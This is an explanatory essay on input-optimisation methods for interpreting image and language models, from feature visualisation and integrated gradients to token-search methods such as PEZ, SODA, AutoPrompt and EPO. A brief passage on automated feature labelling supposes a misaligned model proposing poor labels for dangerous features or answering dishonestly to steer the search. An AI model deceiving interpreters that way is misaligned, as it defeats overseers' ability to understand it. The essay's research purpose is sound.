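# Input optimisation for interpreting text models: discrete tokens and uninformative baselines

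## How input optimisation works on images

Input optimisation is a family of methods for interpreting neural networks. These methods keep a trained network's parameters fixed and vary its input to find out what the network responds to. Some build an input from scratch that strongly activates one part of the network. Others start from a real input, such as a photograph that the network labels "truck", and look for the smallest part of it that the label depends on. Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers before trying them on language models.

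The methods depend on the gradient of one number that the network computes from its input. This number, written f(x) for an input x, can be the activation of a neuron inside the network or an output score such as the logit for "truck", the raw value that a classifier computes before it converts its scores into probabilities. The gradient has one entry for each input value, which measures how fast f would rise if that value increased slightly while the others stayed the same. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradient has 150,528 entries, and a computer obtains all of them in a single backward pass through the network.

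A language model, by contrast, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries. Mathematically, each token is a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the token's own position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying that vector by a table of learned numbers selects the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. The computation after that is continuous, so gradients exist for text too, but only a few isolated points in the embedding space correspond to actual tokens.

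Developers train language models in two main ways. For a masked model, such as Google's BERT of 2018, they replace some of the words with a special [MASK] token, and the model learns to predict the missing words from the text on both sides. For a next-word model, the type behind the GPT series and most chatbots, they supply the beginning of a text, and the model learns to predict the next token. The difference matters when a researcher removes a word to see how the output changes. A masked model is trained on many sentences containing [MASK], so that token can stand in for the removed word. A next-word model usually has no such token, but it does assign a probability to any text, token by token, which gives a rough measure of how natural the text is.

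### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation constructs an input that makes a chosen feature as active as possible. The feature can be a neuron, a direction in the space of activations or an output score. On images the search starts from random noise and aims for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, f(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

where R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural and λ sets its weight. The usual procedure is gradient ascent. Without the penalty, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the step as x ← x + η ∂f/∂x: calculate the gradient, move every pixel a little way along it, repeat. The step size η and the moment to stop are the researcher's choice, and the search finds a local maximum, not necessarily the highest one.

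The penalty is needed because unconstrained ascent ends in noise and fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs, as *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) showed. The paper linked these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that naive optimisation still produces such artefacts in newer networks.

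*SALVE* (2025) uses a simple penalty to visualise sparse-autoencoder latents of an image model, which are features that a second network finds by rewriting the model's activations as a few active directions. The penalty combines the squared pixel values with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The procedure also shifts, scales, rotates and crops the image at random at every step, so that a pattern has to keep exciting the latent despite these changes. A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a generative model produces. Olah and colleagues found these images the most photorealistic, but one can no longer tell what came from the network under study and what came from the generator.

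Even a clean image may show only part of what a feature responds to. In one example, a single optimised image suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. Optimising several images at once, with an extra term that made them differ, produced some without eyes, and fur texture became the better description. Real photographs that activated the neuron broadly supported this description, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

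### Whether the images can be trusted

A visualisation ought to explain how a network handles ordinary photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on Inception-V1, an image classifier. They ran visualisations of its output classes back through the network and compared the activations at each layer with those that real photographs produce. In the first two thirds of the layers, activations for a visualisation were only about as similar to those for photographs of the same class as activations for photographs of unrelated classes are to one another. Similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore processes the visualisation and the photograph in largely different ways, even though both produce the same output score.

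Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose visualisations show unrelated pictures while accuracy barely changes. More generally, they proved that knowing where a function reaches its maximum and minimum, and both values, does not guarantee a correct guess about whether a new input will score closer to the maximum or the minimum. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for convex functions, because another function with the same extremes can behave differently everywhere else.

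In an early reply, *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) optimised pixels directly, whereas the standard method optimises the frequencies that make up an image. They started from an image for which the model gave every class roughly equal probability, penalised sharp differences between adjacent pixels and applied strong random transformations. They then measured the rank correlation between each result's activations and the average activations of 100 photographs of the same class. Over 11 classes, the correlation on ResNet-18, a small classifier, averaged 0.54, compared with 0.50 for individual photographs of the class and 0.41 for photographs of other classes. On InceptionV1, the figures were 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40.

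That is a real improvement on what Geirhos and colleagues had found, but the margin over photographs is smaller than the reported spread of about 0.06. Tagade and Rumbelow also used the measure to tune their method. They tried 125 settings of the random transformations on the goldfish class and kept the one with the highest correlation. I find their case study more persuasive than the averages, because in it they made a prediction that could have failed.

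The image generated for the class "academic gown" contained a light-skinned face, so the researchers predicted that ResNet-18 would do worse on darker-skinned people in gowns. On 50 photographs of each group, it scored 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people, a difference of about six photographs. The researchers responded to the impossibility proof by arguing that a test set guarantees nothing about future inputs either, and that visualisation usefully complements testing. They did not address deliberately misleading networks, and they named language as a next step.

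A 2024 competition used the method to search for trojans, which are hidden triggers that someone has planted in a network. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) concluded that catching trojans reliably would probably take larger batches and careful tuning, which makes the method hard to use at scale.

Later work has clearly improved the images, but it is less clear how far it has settled the doubts. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tested whether networks could classify their own visualisations. ResNet50 recognised the intended class in only 21.3% of images from the standard frequency-based method and 29.4% from MACO, a 2023 refinement. VITAL adjusts an image until the distribution of activations in several layers matches that of real reference photographs, instead of maximising an activation. Its images reached 99.9%, and 58 study participants also rated them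 easier to interpret. Part of this gain comes from the photographs, since an image fitted to the activations of real dogs should look like a dog. The method also loses the independence from data that made *Prototype Generation* attractive.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) notes that someone typically has to inspect a visualisation to decide whether it is reasonable. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies input optimisation to a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain region that responds to faces, the image that showed a face most clearly did not produce the highest activation. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Zimmermann and colleagues found that visualisations gave people no better insight into a network than real data samples did.

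### Mask optimisation

Mask optimisation starts from a real image and asks which part of it the prediction needs. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, gave each pixel u a mask value m(u) between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it:

$$\Phi(x_0; m)(u) = m(u)\,x_0(u) + (1 - m(u))\,r(u)$$

Here x₀ is the original image and r is the replacement, either a constant colour or random noise. A third option is blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours, more widely where the mask deletes more. (The paper's printed formula for blur reverses the convention, with 1 for the strongest blur.) The smallest deletion that destroys the score f_c of class c is then

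$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

The first term grows with the amount of the image deleted, and the second falls as the network stops recognising the object. The reverse approach is to search for the smallest region that is enough on its own for the network to recognise the object, by minimising λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x₀; m)).

Gradient descent on this objective can produce artefacts, as it does in feature visualisation. When the replacement was a constant colour, one mask created sharp artefacts in the sky while the pole, the object in question, remained visible. Fong and Vedaldi therefore learned a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarged it smoothly, added a total-variation penalty, and randomly shifted the image by a few pixels during the 300 steps. They preferred blur as the replacement because constant colours and noise create sharp contrasts more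 easily.

Because the method edits the image, anyone can check its results. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon rather than the jar of sauce, and blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports that the results are highly sensitive to some of the method's settings. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes the need to balance the two terms by fixing the mask's area. It finds the best mask of that size, then looks for the smallest area that reaches a required score. In one of its examples, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image.

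### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients produces an attribution, a score for each part of the input that measures its contribution to the output. The plain gradient measures this poorly because a network's output can level off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the entire rise.

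Their remedy is to collect gradients along the way. Choose a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for missing information; for images they use a black picture, a choice that later work disputes. Then follow the straight line from x′ to the input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves from baseline to input. A computer replaces the integral with the average gradient at evenly spaced points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points usually enough to come within 5%. The attributions satisfy a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the change in output:

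$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

For F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 3), points on the line between them have the form (α, 3α), so x₁ is always the smaller value. The gradient along this line is therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so IG₁ = 1 × 1 = 1 and IG₂ = 3 × 0 = 0. They sum to 1, which equals the rise in output from 0 to 1, as completeness requires.

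If the baseline is instead (1, 0), where F is also 0, the line becomes (1, 3α). Since x₁ does not change, IG₁ = 0. The gradient for x₂ is 1 for the first third of the line and 0 after that, so IG₂ = 3 × ⅓ = 1. The sum is again 1, but x₂ now gets all the credit instead of x₁. Completeness holds for both baselines, so it cannot help to choose between them.

### What the methods take from images

These methods rely on the fact that a blend of two images is still a valid input. Averaging two photographs produces a double exposure in which every pixel has a valid value, so the network can process it even if nothing like it occurred in training. Integrated gradients requires such intermediate inputs at every point along its path. With a black baseline, they are versions of the photograph at increasing brightness.

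Pixels also allow small steps. A gradient describes a function only near the point where it is calculated, so gradient ascent changes each pixel slightly and recalculates the gradient before the next step. Removing detail is also easy, because a researcher can blur a patch without deciding what should replace it. Text has no direct equivalent of either operation. The smallest possible edit swaps one whole token for another, with no word halfway between "cat" and "dog", and a word cannot be slightly blurred.

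## Optimising embeddings and turning the result back into tokens

The simplest way to apply feature visualisation to text is to run gradient ascent on the embeddings, as one would on an image's pixels. The search can end at any point in the embedding space, but only the points that correspond to tokens can be read as text. *ADAPT* (2026) attributes the limited use of feature visualisation on language models mostly to the discreteness of tokens. Researchers have tried several remedies, which differ in which parts of the space they let the search explore and in how they convert the result into text.

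### A language with three tokens

Suppose that a language has only three tokens and that each embedding has two numbers: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 2) and C = (−1.2, 0). A feature of the model depends on an embedding e = (e₁, e₂) as follows:

$$f(e) = 4 - 4e_1^2 - (e_2 - 0.5)^2$$

The squared terms can only lower the score, so the maximum is 4, at (0, 0.5), where both terms are zero. Gradient ascent with small enough steps reaches this point from any starting point. No token lies at (0, 0.5), so the researcher takes the nearest one, A.

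| Token | Embedding | Distance from (0, 0.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.12 | −0.25 |
| B | (0, 2) | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| C | (−1.2, 0) | 1.30 | −2.01 |

B is the furthest of the three from the maximum but has the highest score. Moving one unit sideways from the maximum lowers the score by 4 points, while moving one unit up or down lowers it by only 1, and distance does not reflect this difference. Running the search for longer cannot help, since it has already found the exact maximum. Comparing angles instead of distances would happen to pick B, which lies in the same direction as (0, 0.5), but an angle contains no information about f either.

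The same mismatch appears in real models. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, optimised embeddings directly in a small network trained on image captions. The average cosine similarity between an optimised embedding and its closest word was 0.24, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. After conversion to the nearest words, the optimised inputs produced lower activations than phrases the researchers found by searching ordinary captions for high activations.

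For a single token, one can check the method by trying every token in the vocabulary. *Language Model Features*, a web page of experiments on GPT-2 and Llama, does this for the smallest GPT-2, where trying all 50,257 tokens takes about two seconds. For the first four neurons in the output of the first layer, the best tokens were "Pwr", "Claud", "Peb" and "View", but gradient descent on the embedding returned "for", "im", "G" and "$". On a Llama model with seven billion parameters, the gradient method produced strings such as "called" repeated five times. It produced the same strings on an untrained copy of the model, so they cannot be evidence of anything Llama learned.

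### Mixtures of tokens

Poerner and colleagues also tried limiting the search to mixtures of words. They gave each position in the input a vector x with one adjustable number per word in the vocabulary, and used the softmax function to turn these numbers into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$p_v = \frac{\exp(x_v)}{\sum_w \exp(x_w)}, \qquad e = \sum_v p_v E_v$$

Here E_v is the embedding of word v, so the model receives a weighted average of all the embeddings. When the search ends, the word with the largest weight becomes the text.

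In the three-token language, this still selects A. A mixture of 41% A, 25% B and 34% C lies exactly at (0, 0.5) and scores 4, and A has the largest weight. Plain softmax also did not beat the caption search in Poerner and colleagues' experiments, and in *Language Model Features* it failed to find GPT-2's best tokens.

What did work was the Gumbel-softmax trick, which adds random noise g and a temperature τ:

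$$p_v^{\text{gbl}} = \text{softmax}\!\left[\frac{\log p_v + g_v}{\tau}\right], \qquad g_v = -\log(-\log u_v)$$

Each u_v is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. With this kind of noise, the chance that token v gets the largest weight is exactly p_v. A high temperature keeps the mixture smooth, and lowering it towards zero puts almost all the weight on one token. Poerner and colleagues lowered the temperature slowly because jumping straight to single tokens makes the search unstable.

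With these weights and a low temperature, the example model receives almost pure A about 41% of the time, almost pure C 34% and almost pure B 25%, which gives an average score of about −0.35. The search can no longer use the blend that scored 4, and shifting weight to B now raises the average, up to 1.75 when B has all the weight. Because of the noise, the search scores tokens roughly as the model will eventually receive them.

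Poerner and colleagues tested this on both halves of their network. One half predicts the next word of a caption, and the other predicts visual features of the scene that the caption describes. In both, and in the hidden layers as well as the output layers, Gumbel-softmax inputs activated the target neurons significantly more than the best phrases from the captions. For one visual neuron, the best caption phrase was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.44, and the optimised one was "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", with 64.46. (The misspelling comes from the network's dictionary.)

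The caption search suggested that the neuron for "race" responded to horse racing, while the optimised phrase contained words for both horses and motorcycles. Optimised phrases for the visual half rarely contained function words such as "an" or "to", but those for the language half sometimes included them in the right place, as in "under an" before "umbrella". A caption search could hardly have revealed this contrast, because real captions contain function words whether or not a neuron uses them. However, the researchers assumed that a higher activation makes a better representation, and they did not test whether the optimised phrases helped people understand a neuron better.

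### Trials on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler, in *What does BERT dream of?*, applied the same approach to a much more complex model. They started from one of the ten sentences in a large corpus that most activated the chosen neuron, then let the search change its words. The search could choose word combinations that the corpus lacked, so it should have reached higher activations. In one successful run the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, while the sentence quickly turned into gibberish. But the search often failed to return even to its starting activation. Restricting it to a single word made success more likely, but still not reliable.

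Bäuerle and Wexler looked for the cause by trying every word in the vocabulary at one position. In one sentence, "hands" activated the neuron most, but its weight was very low during the search and could not recover as the temperature fell. Only the word pieces "pile", "gas" and "gles" remained, and none activated the neuron strongly. In another case, "for" activated the neuron strongly, but none of the neighbouring words they examined was among the thirty most activating. Following the gradient leads to "for" only if the activation rises along the way, and here it apparently did not.

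They explain the trick's falling temperature but do not mention its random noise. If they did not use the noise, that may explain part of the trouble, since noise can occasionally let a low-weight word dominate the mixture. Noise would not help with "for", whose neighbours do not indicate its value.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, removed the constraint altogether. They placed one adjustable vector between BERT's special start and end markers, with one entry for each of the 30,522 items in the vocabulary, and let every entry take any value. For each of 924 neurons sampled from all twelve layers, they ran 5,000 steps of gradient ascent, then multiplied the resulting vector by the embedding table and looked for the closest word.

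The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5. The researchers also tried every real word on each neuron, and the most activating ones produced an average of 1.28. The cosine similarity between an optimised input and its closest word was 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the closest word was not the most activating one, so the mismatch in the three-token example is close to universal in BERT.

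Baeumel and colleagues concluded that words are unfaithful explanations of single neurons, because even the best word reaches only about 3% of the possible activation. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. BERT ordinarily receives only real tokens, so an activation of 42.5 comes from inputs that never occur in normal use, and a neuron could still distinguish words well within the much smaller range that words produce. The researchers also say their inputs may be adversarial, like the noise that unconstrained ascent produces on images.

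Groups of neurons gave better results. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues selected the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's highest activation for any word, and maximised their average activation. With ten neurons, the word closest to the result was never the original one. With 250, it was the original for 67% of the words. The selection looks circular, as they acknowledge, because they used each word to choose the neurons that were meant to recover it. But the result does show that gradient ascent can get close to a word's embedding when enough neurons respond strongly to that word.

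### Keeping the search near real tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, went back to optimising embeddings, with several measures to stop them from drifting away. (Jessica Rumbelow is also an author of *Prototype Generation*.) Their target was an output score of a next-word model: the probability of a chosen continuation, such as "girl". In comments on the post, Rumbelow described the procedure. It scales all embeddings to length 1 and keeps the optimised ones at that length, which she said improved performance. It starts from the centres of clusters of tokens, or from points near the target word. It also penalises the distance from each optimised embedding to the nearest token:

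$$\max_{e_1,\dots,e_n} \; \log P(\text{target} \mid e_1,\dots,e_n) - \lambda \sum_i \min_v \lVert e_i - E_v \rVert$$

The penalty reduces the damage from the final conversion to tokens, but it pulls towards the nearest token even when that token is a poor one. If the three-token example includes a penalty equal to the squared distance, ascent from A stops at (0.2, 0.25) and ascent from B stops at (0, 1.25), so each converts back to the token it started from. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting point. Cluster centres are a sensible choice because related tokens tend to lie close together, so different centres start the search among different meanings.

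Rumbelow and Watkins call the method reliable, but they give only examples and no success rate. Their post became known mainly for a side discovery that the tokens nearest to the cluster centres included strange strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", which the models had probably rarely seen in training. When another group's attempt failed, Rumbelow guessed that it lacked a distance penalty. Baeumel and colleagues also reported early signs that pulling inputs towards words makes them easier to interpret.

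A stricter method is to convert the embedding to its nearest token at every step, but doing this naively can leave the search stuck. In the three-token language, the gradient at A is (−8, 1). With a step size of 0.05, the search moves from A to (0.6, 0.05), whose nearest token is still A, so it repeats the same step for ever. With a step size of 0.15, it alternates between A and C and never finds B.

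Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoided this by keeping a continuous point P alongside its nearest token P′. Their algorithm, PEZ, calculates the gradient at the real token and applies it to the continuous point. For a score that one wants to maximise, each step is

$$P' = \text{nearest token to } P, \qquad P \leftarrow P + \eta\, \nabla f(P')$$

Small moves now add up. Starting from A with the same step size of 0.05, P swings from side to side while e₂ rises by 0.05 with each step, because the gradients at A and C both point upwards. After 16 steps, P is at (−0.12, 0.80), and its nearest token is B. One step later, P has moved away from B again, so it helps to record the best token found so far. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) does this with PEZ, running 3,000 steps and returning the prompt with the highest score.

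Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find text that describes a given image. They maximised the similarity between the prompt and the image according to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. Then they generated new images from the prompt and used a separate CLIP model to measure how closely these resembled the original. On images from LAION, a large web collection, PEZ prompts of eight tokens scored 0.697. A specialised tool that uses a captioning model and a bank of keywords scored 0.707 with about 77 tokens and 0.539 when limited to eight. Optimised embeddings that were never converted to text scored 0.408, because they transferred poorly to the image generator.

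The prompts mixed real words with gibberish, but many of the words made sense. For one picture they included "milkyway" and "campfire", its two main elements. This is good evidence that projection can produce usable text that reflects the objective. But this objective is much richer than a neuron's activation, because it compares the prompt with a whole vector representing the image.

### Optimising a label

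*Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (Schulz and Fallows, 2025) uses gradients to search for a label that describes a feature. A good label should let a reader predict where the feature is active. Given the label "animal", for instance, a reader would expect activity on "cat" and "mouse" but not on "chased". Schulz and Fallows used a language model, Llama 3 8B, as the reader. They inserted the label into a question about whether a word in a sentence is an example of that concept, then compared the model's scores for answering 1 or 0 with the feature's actual activity.

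The label is a softmax mixture over the whole vocabulary, and gradient descent adjusts its weights p to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{acc}} - \lambda_{\text{ent}} \sum_i p_i \log p_i + \lambda_{\text{kl}} \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first term measures how badly the label predicts the feature. The second is the entropy of the weights, which is zero when one token has all the weight and grows as the weight spreads out. The third penalises tokens that have low probability under q, the distribution Llama assigns at that point in the question. The method uses no random noise or falling temperature, so it relies on the entropy term to reduce the mixture to one token.

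In the three-token example, the mixture that scores 4 has an entropy of 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. With a penalty of λ times the entropy, pure B scores higher than that mixture once λ exceeds about 2.1. However, pure A also has zero entropy, and a search that gets close enough to it will stay there, so the penalty ensures that the result is a token but not that it is the best one.

Schulz and Fallows tested the method on artificial features whose activity they assigned by hand, so they knew the right answers. The label for animals became "animal" after about 500 steps, and the one for numbers quickly became "number". The label for Chinese text became the Chinese word for "Chinese", although the question was in English. The label for mammals became "mamm", even though the vocabulary contains "mammals".

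The first search for a label for the mammal feature produced "animal", because the training text contained too few non-mammals to penalise the broader label. The search for a palindrome label produced "a". Llama could not recognise palindromes even when given the correct label, so no search over labels could have succeeded. Schulz and Fallows tuned the settings for each feature and searched only for one-token labels.

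They suggest that the method could help with safety, because a misaligned language model might deliberately propose poor labels for dangerous features, and here the labels come from the gradient instead. This removes only part of the risk, because Llama still judges every label and could steer the search to the wrong one by answering dishonestly.

### Recovering a known input

Bäuerle and Wexler failed to maximise single neurons in BERT, but the same technique worked better when they used it to reproduce the activations of an entire layer. They fed in a sentence and saved the layer's activations, then started from a random sentence of the same length and used gradient descent to minimise the difference from the saved activations. This recovered much of the original sentence, especially from the early layers. In some layers, words changed to others with similar meanings, such as "sites" to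 "venues", while commas and words such as "and" changed to seemingly random ones.

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, attempted a harder version. They could calculate gradients through the whole model, but all they knew about the hidden input was the output it had produced. Their algorithm, SODA, looks for the exact input that produced a given set of next-token scores. It works as follows:

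1. Give every input position a vector z with one entry per token, all zero at first, and convert each vector into a softmax mixture at a low, fixed temperature.
2. Run the mixtures through the model, measure how far the output is from the target, and use the gradient to adjust z.
3. Shrink z slightly towards zero, which moves the mixture back towards equal weights.
4. Take the heaviest token at each position and run those real tokens through the model. If the output matches the target, stop.
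5. Otherwise continue, clearing the optimiser's memory of past gradients every 50 steps and restarting from random values every 1,500.

Skapars and colleagues tested SODA on a model with 33 million parameters, using 10,000 random sequences of one to ten tokens. It recovered 79.5% of them exactly, compared with 14.1% for PEZ and 24.6% for a plain search over embeddings. SODA recovered every sequence of up to three tokens but only 13.6% of those with ten. On a model with three billion parameters, it recovered 42.4% of five-token sequences and none with nine or ten. It did better on natural text than on random tokens, recovering 95.7% of sequences from children's stories like those the small model was trained on.

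The gain depended on the shrinking, the resets and a small change to the optimiser. Without these, the mixtures alone did no better than the embedding search, at 23.4%. Removing only the shrinking reduced the rate to 20.0%. This fits what happened to "hands" in BERT, since shrinking lets a token that has lost its weight regain it.

Recovery also has advantages that feature visualisation lacks, whatever the optimiser. The main one is that some sequence of real tokens is known to reach the target exactly. Suppose the three-token model outputs both numbers of the embedding and the target output is (0, 2). The squared distance from the target is zero at B, so gradient descent ends on a token and the conversion loses nothing. When the goal is to maximise f, the best point is (0, 0.5), which is not the embedding of any token.

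Researchers can also tell when a search for a known input has succeeded. SODA checks real tokens at every step and restarts if the output does not match the target. In feature visualisation, the highest activation that real text can produce is unknown unless the input is short enough to try every possibility. A researcher who gets a mediocre activation therefore cannot tell whether the search failed or the neuron responds weakly to all text.

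The target also contains far more information about the input than a single activation does. A full set of next-token scores has tens of thousands of numbers, and earlier theoretical work that Skapars and colleagues cite found that distinct inputs produce distinct internal representations. In the example, an activation of 1.75 isn't enough to identify B, because every point on an ellipse around the maximum gives the same value, including (0.75, 0.5), whose nearest token is A.

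Skapars and colleagues measured the effect of giving SODA less information, on inputs of up to three tokens. When SODA had all the scores for one output token, every match it reported was the true input. When it had only the output token, 98.2% of its reported matches were different inputs that produced the same token. Maximising one neuron is closer to the second case, so even a successful search returns one of many texts that might have activated it as strongly.

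## Searching over real tokens

Another way to avoid converting embeddings into text is to work with real tokens throughout. The search starts from some text, swaps one token for another and keeps the change if the score rises. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a 12-token text has 603,072 possible swaps, and measuring the exact effect of each takes a separate run of the model. Researchers therefore use the gradient to choose which swaps to try.

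### Estimating the effect of a swap

Suppose that the search considers replacing token v with token w at one position, so the input there moves from the embedding E_v to E_w. If the old token serves as the baseline, the completeness property of integrated gradients gives the exact change in the score:

$$f(E_w) - f(E_v) = (E_w - E_v) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(E_v + \alpha (E_w - E_v)\big)\, d\alpha$$

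The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For each candidate, averaging the gradient along the line between the two embeddings would cost more than simply running the model. The shortcut is to assume that the gradient stays the same all the way along the line, so that the gradient at the old token is enough:

$$f(E_w) - f(E_v) \approx (E_w - E_v) \cdot \nabla f(E_v)$$

This is a first-order estimate, so it ignores any curvature in f. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every position in the text, and multiplying these gradients by the embedding table gives estimates for all 603,072 swaps. Without the estimate, the search would need a forward pass for every possible swap, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out.

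Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced the estimate for classifiers that read news articles one character at a time. They wrote it in terms of one-hot vectors, as ∂f/∂x_w − ∂f/∂x_v, which is the same quantity because the chain rule gives ∂f/∂x_w = E_w · ∇f. To make several changes, they recalculated the gradient after each one, added up the estimates and kept the ten most promising sequences of changes at each step.

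In the three-token language, the gradient at A is (−8, 1). Swapping A for B moves the embedding by (−1, 2), so the estimate is 8 + 2 = 10. Swapping A for C moves it by (−2.2, 0), which gives 17.6.

| Swap | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +10 | +2.0 |
| A to C | +17.6 | −1.76 |

The estimate ranks the swap to C first, although that swap lowers the score. On the way from A to C, the score rises from −0.25 to 3.75, then falls to −2.01. The estimate extends the initial slope over the whole distance, so it doesn't account for the fall. At C, the gradient is (9.6, 1), and the estimates are about +21.1 for A and +13.5 for B. A search that relied on estimates alone would therefore return to A and alternate between A and C for ever.

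### Checking the candidates

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used the estimate only to make a shortlist. At each step they took the k tokens with the highest estimates for one position, ran the model on each and kept the best. In the three-token language, a shortlist of two contains both B and C, and running the model shows that only B improves the score. Exact scores also show when the search should keep its current token. At B, the estimate predicts a gain of 6 for either swap, but the swap to A would lower the score by 2.0 and the swap to C by 3.76.

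Shin and colleagues used this search to find out what BERT and RoBERTa, a later masked model, had learned in training. In one experiment, they added a few adjustable tokens and a [MASK] token to the end of each film review. They searched for tokens that led the model to fill the blank with a word matching the review's sentiment. The same tokens had to work for every review, and the researchers measured accuracy on reviews not used in the search.

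For RoBERTa, the best tokens were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". They gave an accuracy of 91.4%, compared with 85.2% for the handwritten "this movie was". For BERT, optimised tokens raised accuracy from 63.2% to 82.3%. In a test of factual knowledge, BERT's first answer was correct 43.3% of the time with optimised prompts and 31.1% with handwritten ones. The optimised prompt for the position an athlete plays was "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which is ungrammatical but clearly about sport.

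These results show that the search can find effective text despite the crude estimate. Shin and colleagues acknowledged that the prompts are hard to interpret and that the search is sometimes brittle. The difficulty of interpreting the prompts mattered little for their purpose, because a prompt only had to draw out a correct answer. It is a bigger problem in feature visualisation, where the text serves as the explanation.

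### How informative the estimate is

*ADAPT* tests the estimate on 50 sparse-autoencoder latents of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The researchers took prompts from earlier searches, drew replacement tokens from the 1,024 with the best estimates, and ran the model on each. A token near the top of the 1,024 was not much more likely to raise the activation than one near the bottom. However, the top ranks contributed a disproportionate share of the total gain, because a few swaps there raised the activation a lot.

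The researchers also drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary. More of the helpful tokens had good estimates than poor ones, so the estimate carries some information. But when they drew tokens from the model's next-token predictions, many of the helpful ones ranked near the very bottom by this estimate. These were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which a shortlist based on the estimate would leave out.

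One possible cause is that the estimate becomes less accurate the further the new token is from the old one. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) searched for tokens like "SolidGoldMagikarp" that a model cannot reliably repeat. At each step, they considered only the 32 tokens closest to the current one. Considering more tokens generally led to fewer discoveries, which they attributed to less accurate estimates. This is plausible, but they did not measure the estimate's error directly.

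In the three-token language, distance from A explains very little of the estimate's error. C is slightly closer to A than B is (2.20 compared with 2.24), but the estimate is off by 19.36 for C and only 8 for B, again because f is more sensitive to sideways moves.

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) proposes averaging the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens, on the conjecture that this approximates f better over long distances. Averaging the gradients at A and C gives (0.8, 1), so the estimated change in f from replacing A becomes +1.2 for B and −1.76 for C. These estimates rank the two swaps correctly, and the one for C is exact. Adding the gradient at B to the average changes the estimates to −1.2 for B and −1.17 for C, so both swaps look harmful and B looks slightly worse. Averaging can therefore help, but the result depends on which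 tokens the search samples.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, built a method for feature visualisation around this kind of search, which they adapted from research on adversarial prompts. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), also addresses readability. A prompt that only has to excite a neuron usually ends up as gibberish, so EPO looks for text t that maximises

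$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1}\big)$$

Here n is the number of tokens and m is the language model used to measure fluency. H is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that m assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The sum divided by n is the text's mean cross-entropy, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises unlikely text. m can differ from the model under study if both split text into the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues found that using a larger model for m led to more understandable prompts.

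Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B, an open next-word model with 12 billion parameters, and measured fluency by the same model's cross-entropy. Excerpts of 12 tokens from the Pile, Pythia's training text, have a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. The researchers treat any cross-entropy below 6, about two standard deviations above the mean, as within the range of ordinary text.

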